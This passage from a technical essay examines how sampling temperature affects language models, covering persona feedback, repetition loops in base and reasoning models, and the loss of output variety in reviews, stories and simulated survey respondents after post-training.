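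Even a model that recognised its output as low-temperature text would still have to reduce the influence of its own words on every later prediction to correct the persona weights. A model can answer a question about temperature without doing this, and training on ordinary text doesn't reward the correction. Recent training data also includes a lot of chatbot output, much of it probably sampled at low temperatures, so a model could learn to treat very predictable text as a sign that a chatbot wrote it. A low temperature would then favour the assistant persona whatever the words were about. This is a conjecture that none of the studies described here tests.

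### An experiment that would isolate feedback

Resetting the temperature to 1 partway through a text separates feedback from direct narrowing. An experimenter could give a base model a prompt that fits several kinds of speaker and generate several hundred openings at each of T = 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.3, with no truncation. They would then continue every opening at T = 1. If there were feedback, the continuations would differ depending on the temperature of their openings.

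Each opening would need several continuations to distinguish two possible changes. The openings may favour one persona more often, which would change its share of all continuations. They may also leave the persona more or less settled, which would change how often continuations of the same opening show the same persona. Nearly all would do so after an opening that fitted only one persona, but not after a bland one that fitted every persona equally well.

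The continuation should move to a new subject, for example from a hotel to the reviewer's journey home. Otherwise a model that only copied phrases from the opening would appear to have kept the persona. Readers or a separate classifier could judge which kind of speaker wrote the continuation, without knowing the opening's sampling temperature. Openings that had become repetitive would need separate analysis, since a model can become more confident in repeated text for reasons unrelated to personas.

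Two further comparisons would test whether authorship matters. A second model could continue the same openings. If its persona shifted in the same way, the text alone would be enough to explain the effect. With a chatbot, the experimenter could present each opening once as the user's message and once as the assistant's. A smaller shift when it is labelled as the assistant's would suggest that the model gives less weight to words presented as its own.

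Detecting the effect may require a large sample. In the example of personas A and B, two words at T = 0.5 raised A's expected weight from 60.0% to 67.8%. With one continuation per opening, detecting a difference of that size with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 590 openings at each temperature. Longer openings might produce a larger difference, unless the model's memory is as short as some of the coin-flip results suggest.

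Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Kim and colleagues came close with their seed answers, where they generated the context under one prompt and continued it under another, but they do not report comparing temperatures.

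## Repetition loops at low temperature

In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same text and rarely stops. Loops are easier to measure than personas because a program can count them, whereas identifying a persona requires judging who seems to be speaking. Several groups have measured how temperature affects loops. A loop continues because the sampler favours the most likely continuation, and each repetition in the context usually makes the next one even more likely.

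### Early measurements

Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, each continuing the start of a web page for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Unbiased sampling | 0.22% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% |
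| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Greedy | 73.66% |

Mild truncation alone made little difference to repetition, but adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k raised the repetition rate about elevenfold. Every sampling method became repetitive once its setting was low enough to resemble greedy decoding.

Human writing rarely stays predictable for many words in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a greedy sampler soon produces a context unlike anything a person would have written, which the model then has to continue.

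They also repeated phrases such as "I don't know" in the context and found that each repetition made the phrase more probable. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

In the appendix of *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated whole sentences up to about 100 times and found that their probability rose. They inserted the repetitions by hand, so the rise came only from the context, not the sampler. When they divided the sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also reached higher probabilities after many repetitions. Greedy decoding tends to produce these likelier sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly. In one example, a model continuing an article about the Moon wrote that the South Crater lies on the edge of the northern highlands, then repeated the sentence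 until the text ended.

### The chance of leaving a loop

Suppose that the token that continues a loop has one serious competitor, and that its logit is higher by a gap Δ. The sampler picks the competitor, and so leaves the loop, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

With a gap of 3, the chance of leaving at each step is 4.7% at T = 1 and 0.25% at T = 0.5. If repetition widens the gap to 6, these chances fall to 0.25% and 0.0006%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. The wider gap makes leaving 19 times less likely at T = 1 and about 400 times less likely at T = 0.5.

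Most loops contain many tokens, and the sampler could leave at any of them. At low temperatures, nearly all escapes happen at the token with the smallest gap. In a loop of 20 tokens with one gap of 3 and nineteen gaps of 6, the token with the gap of 3 accounts for about half of the escapes at T = 1 and 95% at T = 0.5.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a loop to a well that traps a particle, where the gap is the depth of the well and the temperature is the strength of the random kicks. He measured the gaps in two small base models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In each model, greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts, usually with a cycle of about 22 tokens. While the text stays in the loop, the context is the same at any temperature, so the exact chance of escape at every temperature can be calculated from the logits of one greedy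 run. Farid confirmed some of these figures by sampling.

In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. The last three columns apply the formula above to these gaps, assuming a single competitor:

| Cycle | Smallest gap | Escape at T = 1 | Escape at T = 0.5 | Escape at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 41% | 33% | 23% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 8.9% | 0.94% | 0.04% |
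| 20th | 3.63 | 2.6% | 0.07% | 0.0006% |

Temperature has less effect in the second cycle of a repetition loop than in any later one. In the second cycle, a text at T = 0.5 is only slightly more likely to stay in the loop than one at T = 1, but by the sixth it is about a tenth as likely to escape. A low temperature therefore traps text mainly by keeping it in the loop long enough for this difference to grow.

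Farid freely sampled 120 texts of 200 tokens at each temperature. At T = 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop. At T = 0.5, the shares were 27% and 48%. At T = 0.7, they were at most 6%, and no text ended in a loop at T = 0.9 or above.

Truncation can make a loop impossible to escape. Min-p with m = 0.1 removes every token whose logit is more than 2.30 below the top one, because exp(−2.30) is 0.1. The median GPT-2 loop passed this threshold by its sixth cycle, so about half of the loops would have been inescapable by then, even at T = 1. With m = 0.05 the threshold is 3.00, which the median loop had passed by its twentieth cycle. These figures assume that the software applies min-p before temperature. If it applies a temperature of 0.5 first, the thresholds are halved and loops become inescapable earlier.

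### Whether a loop can last forever

If the sampler uses temperature alone, some escape is possible at every step, but a text may still never leave a loop. That depends on whether the chances of escape in successive cycles add up to a finite total. Farid proves what happens for three ways in which the gap might change:

- If it grows by at least a fixed amount each cycle, the chances of escape shrink so fast that some texts never leave, at any temperature.
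- If it grows as γ × ln(c), where c is the number of cycles and γ a constant, the chance of escape falls roughly as c^(−γ/T). Some texts then stay forever if T is below γ, and all of them leave otherwise. The urn behaves like this with γ = 1, which is why its threshold was at T = 1.
- If it levels off, every text eventually leaves, but the expected wait grows exponentially as T falls.

Of the three patterns, levelling off best fit the measured gaps in 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. None of these loops would be permanent, but many would outlast any practical text. With a gap of 4.2 at one weak point per cycle, a text would stay in the loop for an average of about 70 more cycles at T = 1 and 4,400 at T = 0.5. At 23 tokens per cycle, 4,400 cycles is around 100,000 tokens.

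A claim that a model "gets stuck below T = 0.5" therefore needs to specify a text length. In GPT-2, a typical loop had a 50% chance of continuing for one cycle at T = 0.67 and for 1,024 cycles at T = 0.40.

Larger models had deeper loops. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1B, the median final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature needed for a 50% chance of escaping the loop within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. These results come from a single-author preprint, and Farid leaves open whether the trend continues in models above a billion parameters, the largest size tested.

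### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became a practical problem again with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens at least 20 times.

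All nine models looped at low temperatures, and the loops became rarer as the temperature rose. The experimenters kept each model's default top-k and top-p, so truncation may have contributed too. Under greedy decoding, the rates for two groups of models were:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
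| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

A distilled model, or student, learns from text that a stronger teacher model wrote. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause of loops. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

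The two Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. They often solved the problem and then got stuck repeating that they would present the answer, so they had more opportunities to loop on easy problems.

The larger models in Pipis and colleagues' study looped less, although Farid found that larger models have deeper loops. The two results are compatible because Pipis and colleagues counted how many responses contained a loop, while Farid measured how hard a loop was to leave. The studies also used different kinds of models, since Farid's were small base models.

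### How imperfect learning leads to loops

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which learning errors can cause loops, one of which they call risk aversion. At some point in a proof, a writer may take the next step or restate a known fact. The right next step depends on the problem, but restating is always possible. Suppose the training data contains n equally common types of problem, each with its own correct next step, and writers take this step with probability 1 − p and restate a fact with probability p.

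A model that can't tell the types apart has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Let q(0) be its probability of restating and q(i) its probability of taking step i. Its average training loss is

−p × ln q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ ln q(i)

The loss is lowest when q(0) = p and every q(i) = (1 − p)/n. The model then restates facts at the right rate but divides the remaining probability among n possible steps. Once n exceeds (1 − p)/p, restating is its most likely action, even if the writers usually made progress.

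With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating has a probability of 30% and each step 14%. Temperature then has opposite effects on this model and on one that has learned to recognise the right step:

| Chance of restating | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the right step | 30% | 16% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Model that can't tell the steps apart | 30% | 48% | 90% | 100% |

Repetition loops follow the same arithmetic as a minority persona with predictable wording, which wins at low temperatures because the majority persona's probability is spread over many words. For a model that has learned well, a low temperature makes this kind of loop less likely.

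To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on walks through a graph. Each walk began at a start point connected to a hub, and one of the five paths out of the hub led to the goal. At every point, the walk moved towards the goal 70% of the time and otherwise jumped back to the start. Jumping back was easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub was hard. Under greedy decoding, the network mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the choice at the hub easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

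The other mechanism is repetition of the same error. In a second version of the task, the training walks took a random path each time they reached the hub, and returned to the start after a dead end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the five paths, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding always picked the most probable path, so the network kept entering the same dead ends and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, it succeeded in about 99%.

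Feedback can't fully explain these persistent preferences. The network's favourite path at the hub stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time, which could be because it had just taken that path. But its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Some loops therefore start because the model's predictions were uneven in the same way all along. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the small networks after Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how the training had handled padding. The error didn't affect the tests on AIME.)

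Real responses showed similar patterns. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how the problem forms its two-letter words. When QwQ-32B continued the same text from just before the final loop, it made progress and never looped. The experimenters also sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check them for useful insights. GPT-5 found useful insights in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and in only one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

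On another problem, the teacher corrected the student's mistake when it took over early in the response, but when it took over after many more repetitions, all five of its greedy continuations looped. The repetitive text may have caused this, as the feedback account would predict. However, the later takeover also came at a different step of the solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repetition.

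### Raising the temperature

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because raising it helps a model leave loops without correcting the errors that led to them. In a version of the graph task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network at T = 1 needed an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and succeeded 72% of the time. In the task with five equally good paths, where the learning errors were tiny, the network's walks at T = 1 were about as long as those in the training data. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

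Model makers publish recommended temperatures partly for this reason. According to Farid, DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 to "prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and the Qwen team recommends 0.6 for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. A user who follows this advice avoids most loops but still samples below T = 1, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens.

Farid's tests suggest that the useful temperature range can be narrow. He classed a GPT-2 text as repetitive or incoherent if it went beyond limits based on human writing. The share of texts that passed both tests peaked at 82% at T = 0.8 and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9. The tests are automatic measures of repetition and surprise, so a text could pass both without making sense.

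He also gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It reached the answer in 61% of cases at T = 0.6, 28% at T = 0.2 and 22% at T = 1. No response repeated itself word for word. At T = 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, which a count of exact repetitions would not detect, and 13 of the 18 responses reached the token limit. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

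Farid then tried three ways of controlling loops in GPT-2:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts at T = 0.3 from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Returning to the first token of the loop and sampling again from there removed every exact loop at T = 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Adjusting the temperature continuously, based on repetition and surprise, produced coherent texts in 21% to 83% of cases. The best fixed temperature achieved 82%.

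He concludes that the controllers fail because they change only the sampler's randomness, while the cause of the repetition remains in the context. That would be a feedback effect, though low-temperature sampling elsewhere in the text could also cause some of the remaining repetition. Resetting the temperature to 1 once a loop had formed would separate the two effects.

### Copying and the inferred speaker

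Loops show that a model's own output influences what it generates next. Repetition makes the loop's next token more likely relative to its competitors, and a low temperature magnifies the difference. A persona could become dominant in a similar way, but loops alone are weak evidence that this happens, because a model could produce them by copying recent text without inferring anything about the speaker. Holtzman and colleagues found that even randomly sampled phrases became more probable with each repetition. This supports the copying explanation, since such phrases give little reason to prefer one kind of author over another.

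Another experiment with the graph task shows that copying and inference can be hard to tell apart. Pipis and colleagues replaced 1 in 1,000 training walks with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the hub. An ideal predictor would treat these walks as the work of a second, very rare author. An ordinary walk makes the round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the looping author always makes it, so each round trip multiplies the odds on the looping author by about 4.8. Those odds start at 999 to 1 against, and five round trips would raise the looping author's probability to 71%.

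The trained network behaved much as this calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 in most walks as the loop continued. When the network was trained without the looping walks, that probability stayed roughly constant or fell. At T = 0.2, in the version of the task without exploration, including these rare walks in the training data raised the average number of returns from about 6 to 34. This looks like lock-in on a rare persona with a single habit, but a network that had learned to continue any sufficiently long loop would behave the same way.

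Pipis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data has a similar effect, since it contains a few documents that repeat the same text many times. A model in a loop may therefore infer that the document is repetitive, but this doesn't determine who is writing it.

This distinction could greatly change the odds in the hotel review example. They start at 1.5 to 1 in favor of the terse reviewer, who is 3.5 times as likely as the gushing one to choose "good". If a low temperature makes the model write "The room was good" ten times, and the model treats each "good" as a fresh choice by the reviewer, the odds rise to about 400,000 to 1. If it treats the last nine as copies, the odds are only 5.25 to 1. The text would be identical in both cases, so the difference would show only when the model stopped repeating the sentence and wrote something new.

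## How varied the personas are from one run to the next

A low temperature may also reduce the differences between texts generated from the same prompt. If the model settles more often on the persona that is most probable at the start, a hundred stories should have fewer kinds of narrator, and there should be fewer distinct opinions among a hundred simulated voters. Several groups have measured this variety while changing the sampler, the training or the prompt.

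The effects such a study can detect depend on the length of each output. If a program repeatedly asks a model to pick one answer from a list, using a fresh prompt each time, no answer influences a later one, so a low temperature can cause direct narrowing but no feedback. Both can occur in a story of several hundred words, because earlier words influence later ones.

### Variety lost in post-training

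Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different implied authors. In literary theory, an implied author is the kind of author a text suggests, who may differ from both the real author and the narrator, and this is close to what persona means here. Hamilton blames overfitting during post-training. The finding is about differences between early models, so it doesn't show what temperature does.

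A comparison of models built on the same base gives clearer evidence about training. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked several models for ten reviews of each of 742 books, and collected ten human reviews of each book from Goodreads, a website for readers. A classifier then labelled every review as positive or negative. The middle column gives the share of books whose reviews were all positive. The last column is a rough calculation of the share of positive reviews that would produce this result if it were the same for every book:

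| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Implied share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B, base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on example responses | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, trained on human preferences | 82.1% | 98% |

Vicuna and Llama-2-chat both started from the base model in the second row. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's post-trained models, produced only positive reviews for every book when given the same simple prompt. The middle column counts books with unanimous reviews, which exaggerates small differences between models, so the last column is a useful check on it.

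In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of variety in fiction. They generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts with five open models, all at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95. The instruction-tuned version of each model wrote less varied stories than its base version, and putting the prompt in a chat format usually reduced variety further. The developers of the two OLMo models had published versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could trace where the loss occurred. Most of it came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Later reinforcement learning had little effect.

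Each of the 50 stories continued a different human-written opening of 20 tokens. These openings contain clues about their authors, so a model that used the clues well should have written in many different voices. The instruction-tuned models may have used these clues less, which would fit the claim by Kang and colleagues that post-training weakens the context's influence on the speaker's personality. Alternatively, the models may have inferred different authors but still given every story a similar plot. The measures of variety don't distinguish between these explanations.

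Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, varied the strength of instruction tuning. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on more fiction, then added to it a fraction of the weight changes that instruction tuning had made to the original base model. As they increased this fraction, the model followed prompts more closely and finished its stories more often, but the stories became more alike. The temperature was 1 in all of these tests, so the loss of variety came from the model's own probabilities.

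### Higher temperatures for reviews and stories

Wu and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost variety by varying the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p from 0.9 to 1. Higher settings made the reviews somewhat more varied, but they remained far more positive than human reviews. The 82.1% figure for Llama-2-chat already comes from a temperature of 1.2 with no truncation.

At the same settings, asking for reviews in the voice of a named person, rotating through ten names, reduced the 82.1% to 58.1%. By the same rough calculation as in the table, the share of positive reviews fell from 98% to about 95%. Each name also changes the prompt, so some of the added variety comes from using ten different prompts.

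The temperature could rise only so far before many reviews became incoherent. Wu and colleagues discarded any review with a perplexity above 20, meaning that its tokens had a typical probability below 5%. At T = 1.5 with no truncation, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews passed when the prompt named no reviewer, and 39% passed when it did. A top-p of 0.9 raised both figures to about 99%. The perplexity filter may hide some of the variety that a high temperature creates, because an unusual but readable review is more likely to fail than a conventional one.

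Another test, like the proposed experiment to isolate feedback, changed the temperature partway through the text, lowering it steadily from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. The reviews of each book still covered a narrow range of topics, although feedback should have turned varied openings into varied reviews.

This is weak evidence against feedback, because the starting temperature was so high. At T = 10, a word that was 22,000 times as likely as another becomes only 2.7 times as likely. The reviews therefore probably began as near-gibberish, which is not evidence for any particular kind of reviewer. Openings sampled at a temperature such as 1.3 would be a better test, since they could differ and still make sense.

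Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested the effect of temperature on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary instruction-tuned model and one they had trained to write varied stories. They trained the second on the extra fiction described above and then with reinforcement learning, which gave a higher reward when ten stories written from the same prompt differed in genre, tone, style and names.

For each of 100 new prompts, both models wrote ten stories of up to 700 tokens. A separate program represented the meaning of each story as a list of numbers and measured the average distance between stories from the same prompt. On this scale, 0 means that two stories have the same representation and 1 is the greatest possible distance:

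| Temperature | Ordinary model | Model trained for variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.116 | 0.215 |
| 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.225 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.226 |
| 1.1 | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 | 0.138 | 0.236 |

Human stories written for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297. The ordinary model was much less varied at T = 1.2 than the model with extra training was at T = 0.8. Raising the ordinary model's temperature from 1 to 1.2 closed about 8% of the gap to human writers, while the extra training closed 59% at T = 1.

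The ordinary model's average distance rose by 0.022, or 19%, between T = 0.8 and T = 1.2. This effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance, because when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos repeated the test five times at T = 1, the model's results had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

They also used another language model to sort the stories into nine genres. At T = 1, ten stories by the ordinary model covered an average of 1.9 genres, compared with 3.4 for the model trained for variety. Raising the temperature of the model trained for variety made names, tones and styles slightly more varied but barely changed the variety of genres. They don't give this breakdown for the ordinary model, whose genres might respond differently.

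Names may respond more than genres because a single token can determine a name, and the sampler acts on one token at a time. A genre depends on the whole plot, and the prompt may already suggest it. The genre measurement is also imprecise, since the model that did the sorting agreed with human readers only 83% of the time.

These stories were long enough for feedback to occur, but each used a single temperature, so the results can't separate the effects of feedback from those of direct narrowing.

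### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also use language models to imitate groups of people in surveys. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with Phi-3 Mini, a small instruction-tuned model. One was to prompt the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The other was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned, each on Reddit posts by members of one group.

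The survey had 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes. For the main results, each simulated group answered every question 500 times at T = 0.9. A separate test used temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. The table gives the average variance of the answers, on a scale where they run from 0 to 1, and the average distance from the answers of real respondents:

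| Temperature | Variance, prompted | Variance, fine-tuned | Distance from people, prompted | Distance from people, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.223 |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.230 | 0.214 |
| 0.8 | 0.073 | 0.108 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.192 |

The variance of the prompted personas rose by 15% over this range but stayed below that of real people, even at T = 1. The fine-tuned versions were more varied at T = 0.6 than the prompted personas were at T = 1, and often more varied than the real respondents. As in the story experiment, changing the training affected variety more than changing the temperature within the tested range.

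The loss of variety is more serious on some questions than these averages show. Williams and colleagues report that at low temperatures, several questions received the same answer nearly every time. Even at T = 0.9, each group of prompted personas was unanimous on between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions.

Many uncommon answers can disappear with only a small change in average variance. Suppose a question has two options and the model chooses the less popular one 1% of the time at T = 1. The chance that this option never appears in 500 answers is less than 1%. At T = 0.6, the model chooses it only 0.05% of the time, and the chance that it never appears rises to 79%. The variance would hardly change, because the option was already rare, but all 500 answers would probably be the same.

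Raising the temperature also made the models give more answers that matched none of the available options. At T = 0.9, about 5% to 6% of the prompted personas' answers were invalid, as were 5.5% to 14.4% of the fine-tuned versions' answers. Williams and colleagues chose this temperature as a compromise between invalid answers and identical ones.

The order of the options mattered more than the temperature. Reversing the order changed the average answer by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the models tended to favour options near the end of the list. A low temperature strengthens whichever preference the model already has, so some of the apparent agreement between simulated respondents may come from a preference for a position in the list rather than a shared opinion.

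The survey could detect only direct narrowing, because the model answered each question without its earlier answers in the context. Williams and colleagues mention another design, in which the model would complete a whole questionnaire with its previous answers kept in the context. Each answer would then become evidence about who is responding.

The earlier example of personas A and B shows how the two designs would differ. Suppose they are two kinds of respondent, and "a" and "b" are the possible answers to each of two questions. The figures give the chance that both answers are "a":

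| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each question asked separately | 36% | 47.9% |
| First answer kept in the context | 42% | 58.5% |

At T = 1, keeping the first answer raises this chance by 6 percentage points, as it should for a consistent respondent. At T = 0.5, it raises the chance by nearly 11 points. Running both designs at several temperatures would therefore show whether feedback makes simulated respondents more alike than direct narrowing alone does.

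### Simulating one person or twenty

The clearest finding that temperature makes no difference comes from *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026). The study used the results of 29 real tests in which 2,073 people chose between visual designs for products such as websites and apps. GPT-4.1, OpenAI's post-trained model, received the same images and questions. In the main set-up, it simulated 20 people in each output, using a description of the whole group.

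Kuric and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same design and 1 when every design is equally popular:

| | Entropy | Tasks where the choices differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.86 | – |
| Twenty people per output, T = 1, top-p = 1 | 0.93 | 44% |
| The same with T = 0.2 | 0.94 | 41% |
| The same with top-p = 0.2 | 0.94 | 38% |
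| One person at a time, T = 1, top-p = 1 | 0.28 | 91% |

Each altered set-up was run only once, after three runs of the main one had given similar results. With 78 tasks, a comparison of the percentages in the last column would probably miss any change smaller than about 22 points. The entropy is stronger evidence, because it varied little between tasks and its average hardly changed.

Simulating 20 people in one output may explain why temperature had so little effect. Suppose that, under the model's probabilities, 60% of people prefer the first of two designs. If the model simulates one person at a time, T = 0.2 raises the share of votes for this design from 60% to 88%, and the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.52. If it generates the votes of 20 people together, the most likely result is 12 votes to 8, so even greedy decoding would produce a divided group, with an entropy of 0.97.

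A low temperature thus favours the most likely vote in one case and the most likely distribution of votes in the other. Describing a mixed group also works against the usual feedback, because the model's earlier answers are evidence about the group so far and need not suggest that one persona is giving all the answers. After several votes for the first design, the model may therefore add some for the second.

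GPT-4.1 showed little variety when it simulated one person at a time. Its entropy was 0.28, which with two designs corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5%. Some of that variety may have come from the prompts, which described different people, and a low temperature would not remove differences of that kind. Kuric and colleagues changed the temperature and top-p only in the group set-up, so their results don't show how either setting affects individual personas.

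The same team used a nearly identical design in *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), which asked GPT-4.1 where people would first click in an image of a website, app or diagram to complete a task. The human data came from 12 studies with 3,431 participants. In the main set-up, the model predicted how many clicks each part of the image would receive.

This time the simulated group was less varied than the real one. Its entropy was 0.43, compared with 0.61 for the real group. On average, the real clicks in each task fell on nine different elements and the simulated clicks on about five. GPT-4.1 usually gave most of the clicks to a single element, which was sometimes the wrong one. So in the same kind of set-up, GPT-4.1 exaggerated disagreement about designs and understated it about clicks. A higher temperature could not correct both errors, because it would spread the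 choices more evenly in both cases.

Kuric and colleagues again tested T = 0.2 and top-p = 0.2, and conclude that changing the sampler brought no worthwhile improvement in realism. The model also answered open-ended questions about its clicks. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same average meaning, answers from the main set-up scored 0.86 to 0.96 against those from the altered set-ups, which included the two sampler settings, other kinds of persona and a newer model. The main set-up's answers scored only 0.70 against those of real people.

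Because the model reported totals, this test could show whether the sampler narrowed the reported distribution of clicks, but not whether a low temperature would make individual simulated users click on the same thing or whether one click would influence the next.

### How much variety the sampler can still remove

These results could mean that temperature is nearly useless for controlling how varied a post-trained model's outputs are. Kuric and colleagues predicted that it would have a minimal effect on simulated preferences, and they consider the prediction confirmed. Wu and colleagues concluded that adjusting the sampler was not enough to make generated reviews as varied as human ones, and they suspect that post-training is the cause.

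A simple calculation supports part of this view. Suppose each review is either positive or negative, and a single token decides which. The base model writes a positive review 75% of the time and the chat model 98% of the time, as in the rough estimates for Llama-2. The table shows what temperature would do to each:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, base model | 90% | 75% | 68% |
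| Chance that two reviews disagree, base model | 18% | 37.5% | 44% |
| Positive reviews, chat model | 99.96% | 98% | 93% |
| Chance that two reviews disagree, chat model | 0.08% | 3.9% | 13% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes disagreement 19.5 percentage points less common in the base model but only about 4 points less common in the chat model. Post-training has already produced most of the reduction in disagreement that the low temperature would. In this example, post-training has the same effect as sampling the base model at T = 0.28.

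The same calculation suggests why a higher temperature restores so little variety. The sampler would need a temperature of about 3.5 to bring the chat model back to 75% positive reviews, but about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews already failed the coherence test at 1.5. Temperature changes every token, including those where only one word would be grammatical, so raising it enough to undo the preference for praise also adds errors elsewhere. The calculated temperatures are only illustrative because real reviews express an opinion through many words.

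However, lowering the temperature easily removes the little variety the chat model has left. In a thousand reviews, it would write about 20 negative ones at T = 1 and usually none at T = 0.5. The base model would still write about 100 at T = 0.5. The temperature might seem unimportant to someone who looked only at the average opinion, but someone looking for minority opinions could lose nearly all of them.

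The measurements also contradict the strongest version of the claim. The variety of ordinary stories rose by 19% between T = 0.8 and T = 1.2, and the variance of prompted survey personas rose by 15% between T = 0.6 and T = 1. The repetition loops described earlier are further evidence against it, because temperature had a large effect on how often the post-trained reasoning models looped. Post-training seems to limit temperature's effect on the choice of persona or opinion more than its other effects.

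The failure of high temperatures to restore variety is also weak evidence about how much low temperatures can reduce it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested no temperature below 0.8, and Williams and colleagues none below 0.6. The two studies that tested temperatures as low as 0.2 did so only when the model was describing groups.

The results for stories and single answers can't be compared directly to measure the effect of feedback. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 reduced the variety of the ordinary model's stories by 7% and the variance of the prompted personas' answers by 6%. However, the first figure measures the meaning of whole stories and the second the position of answers on a scale, and the experiments used different models. If the measures were equivalent, the similar reductions would suggest that feedback added almost nothing in the stories. A fair comparison would use the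 same model and classify the same feature, such as whether the speaker is hostile or friendly, in both a one-word answer and a full story.

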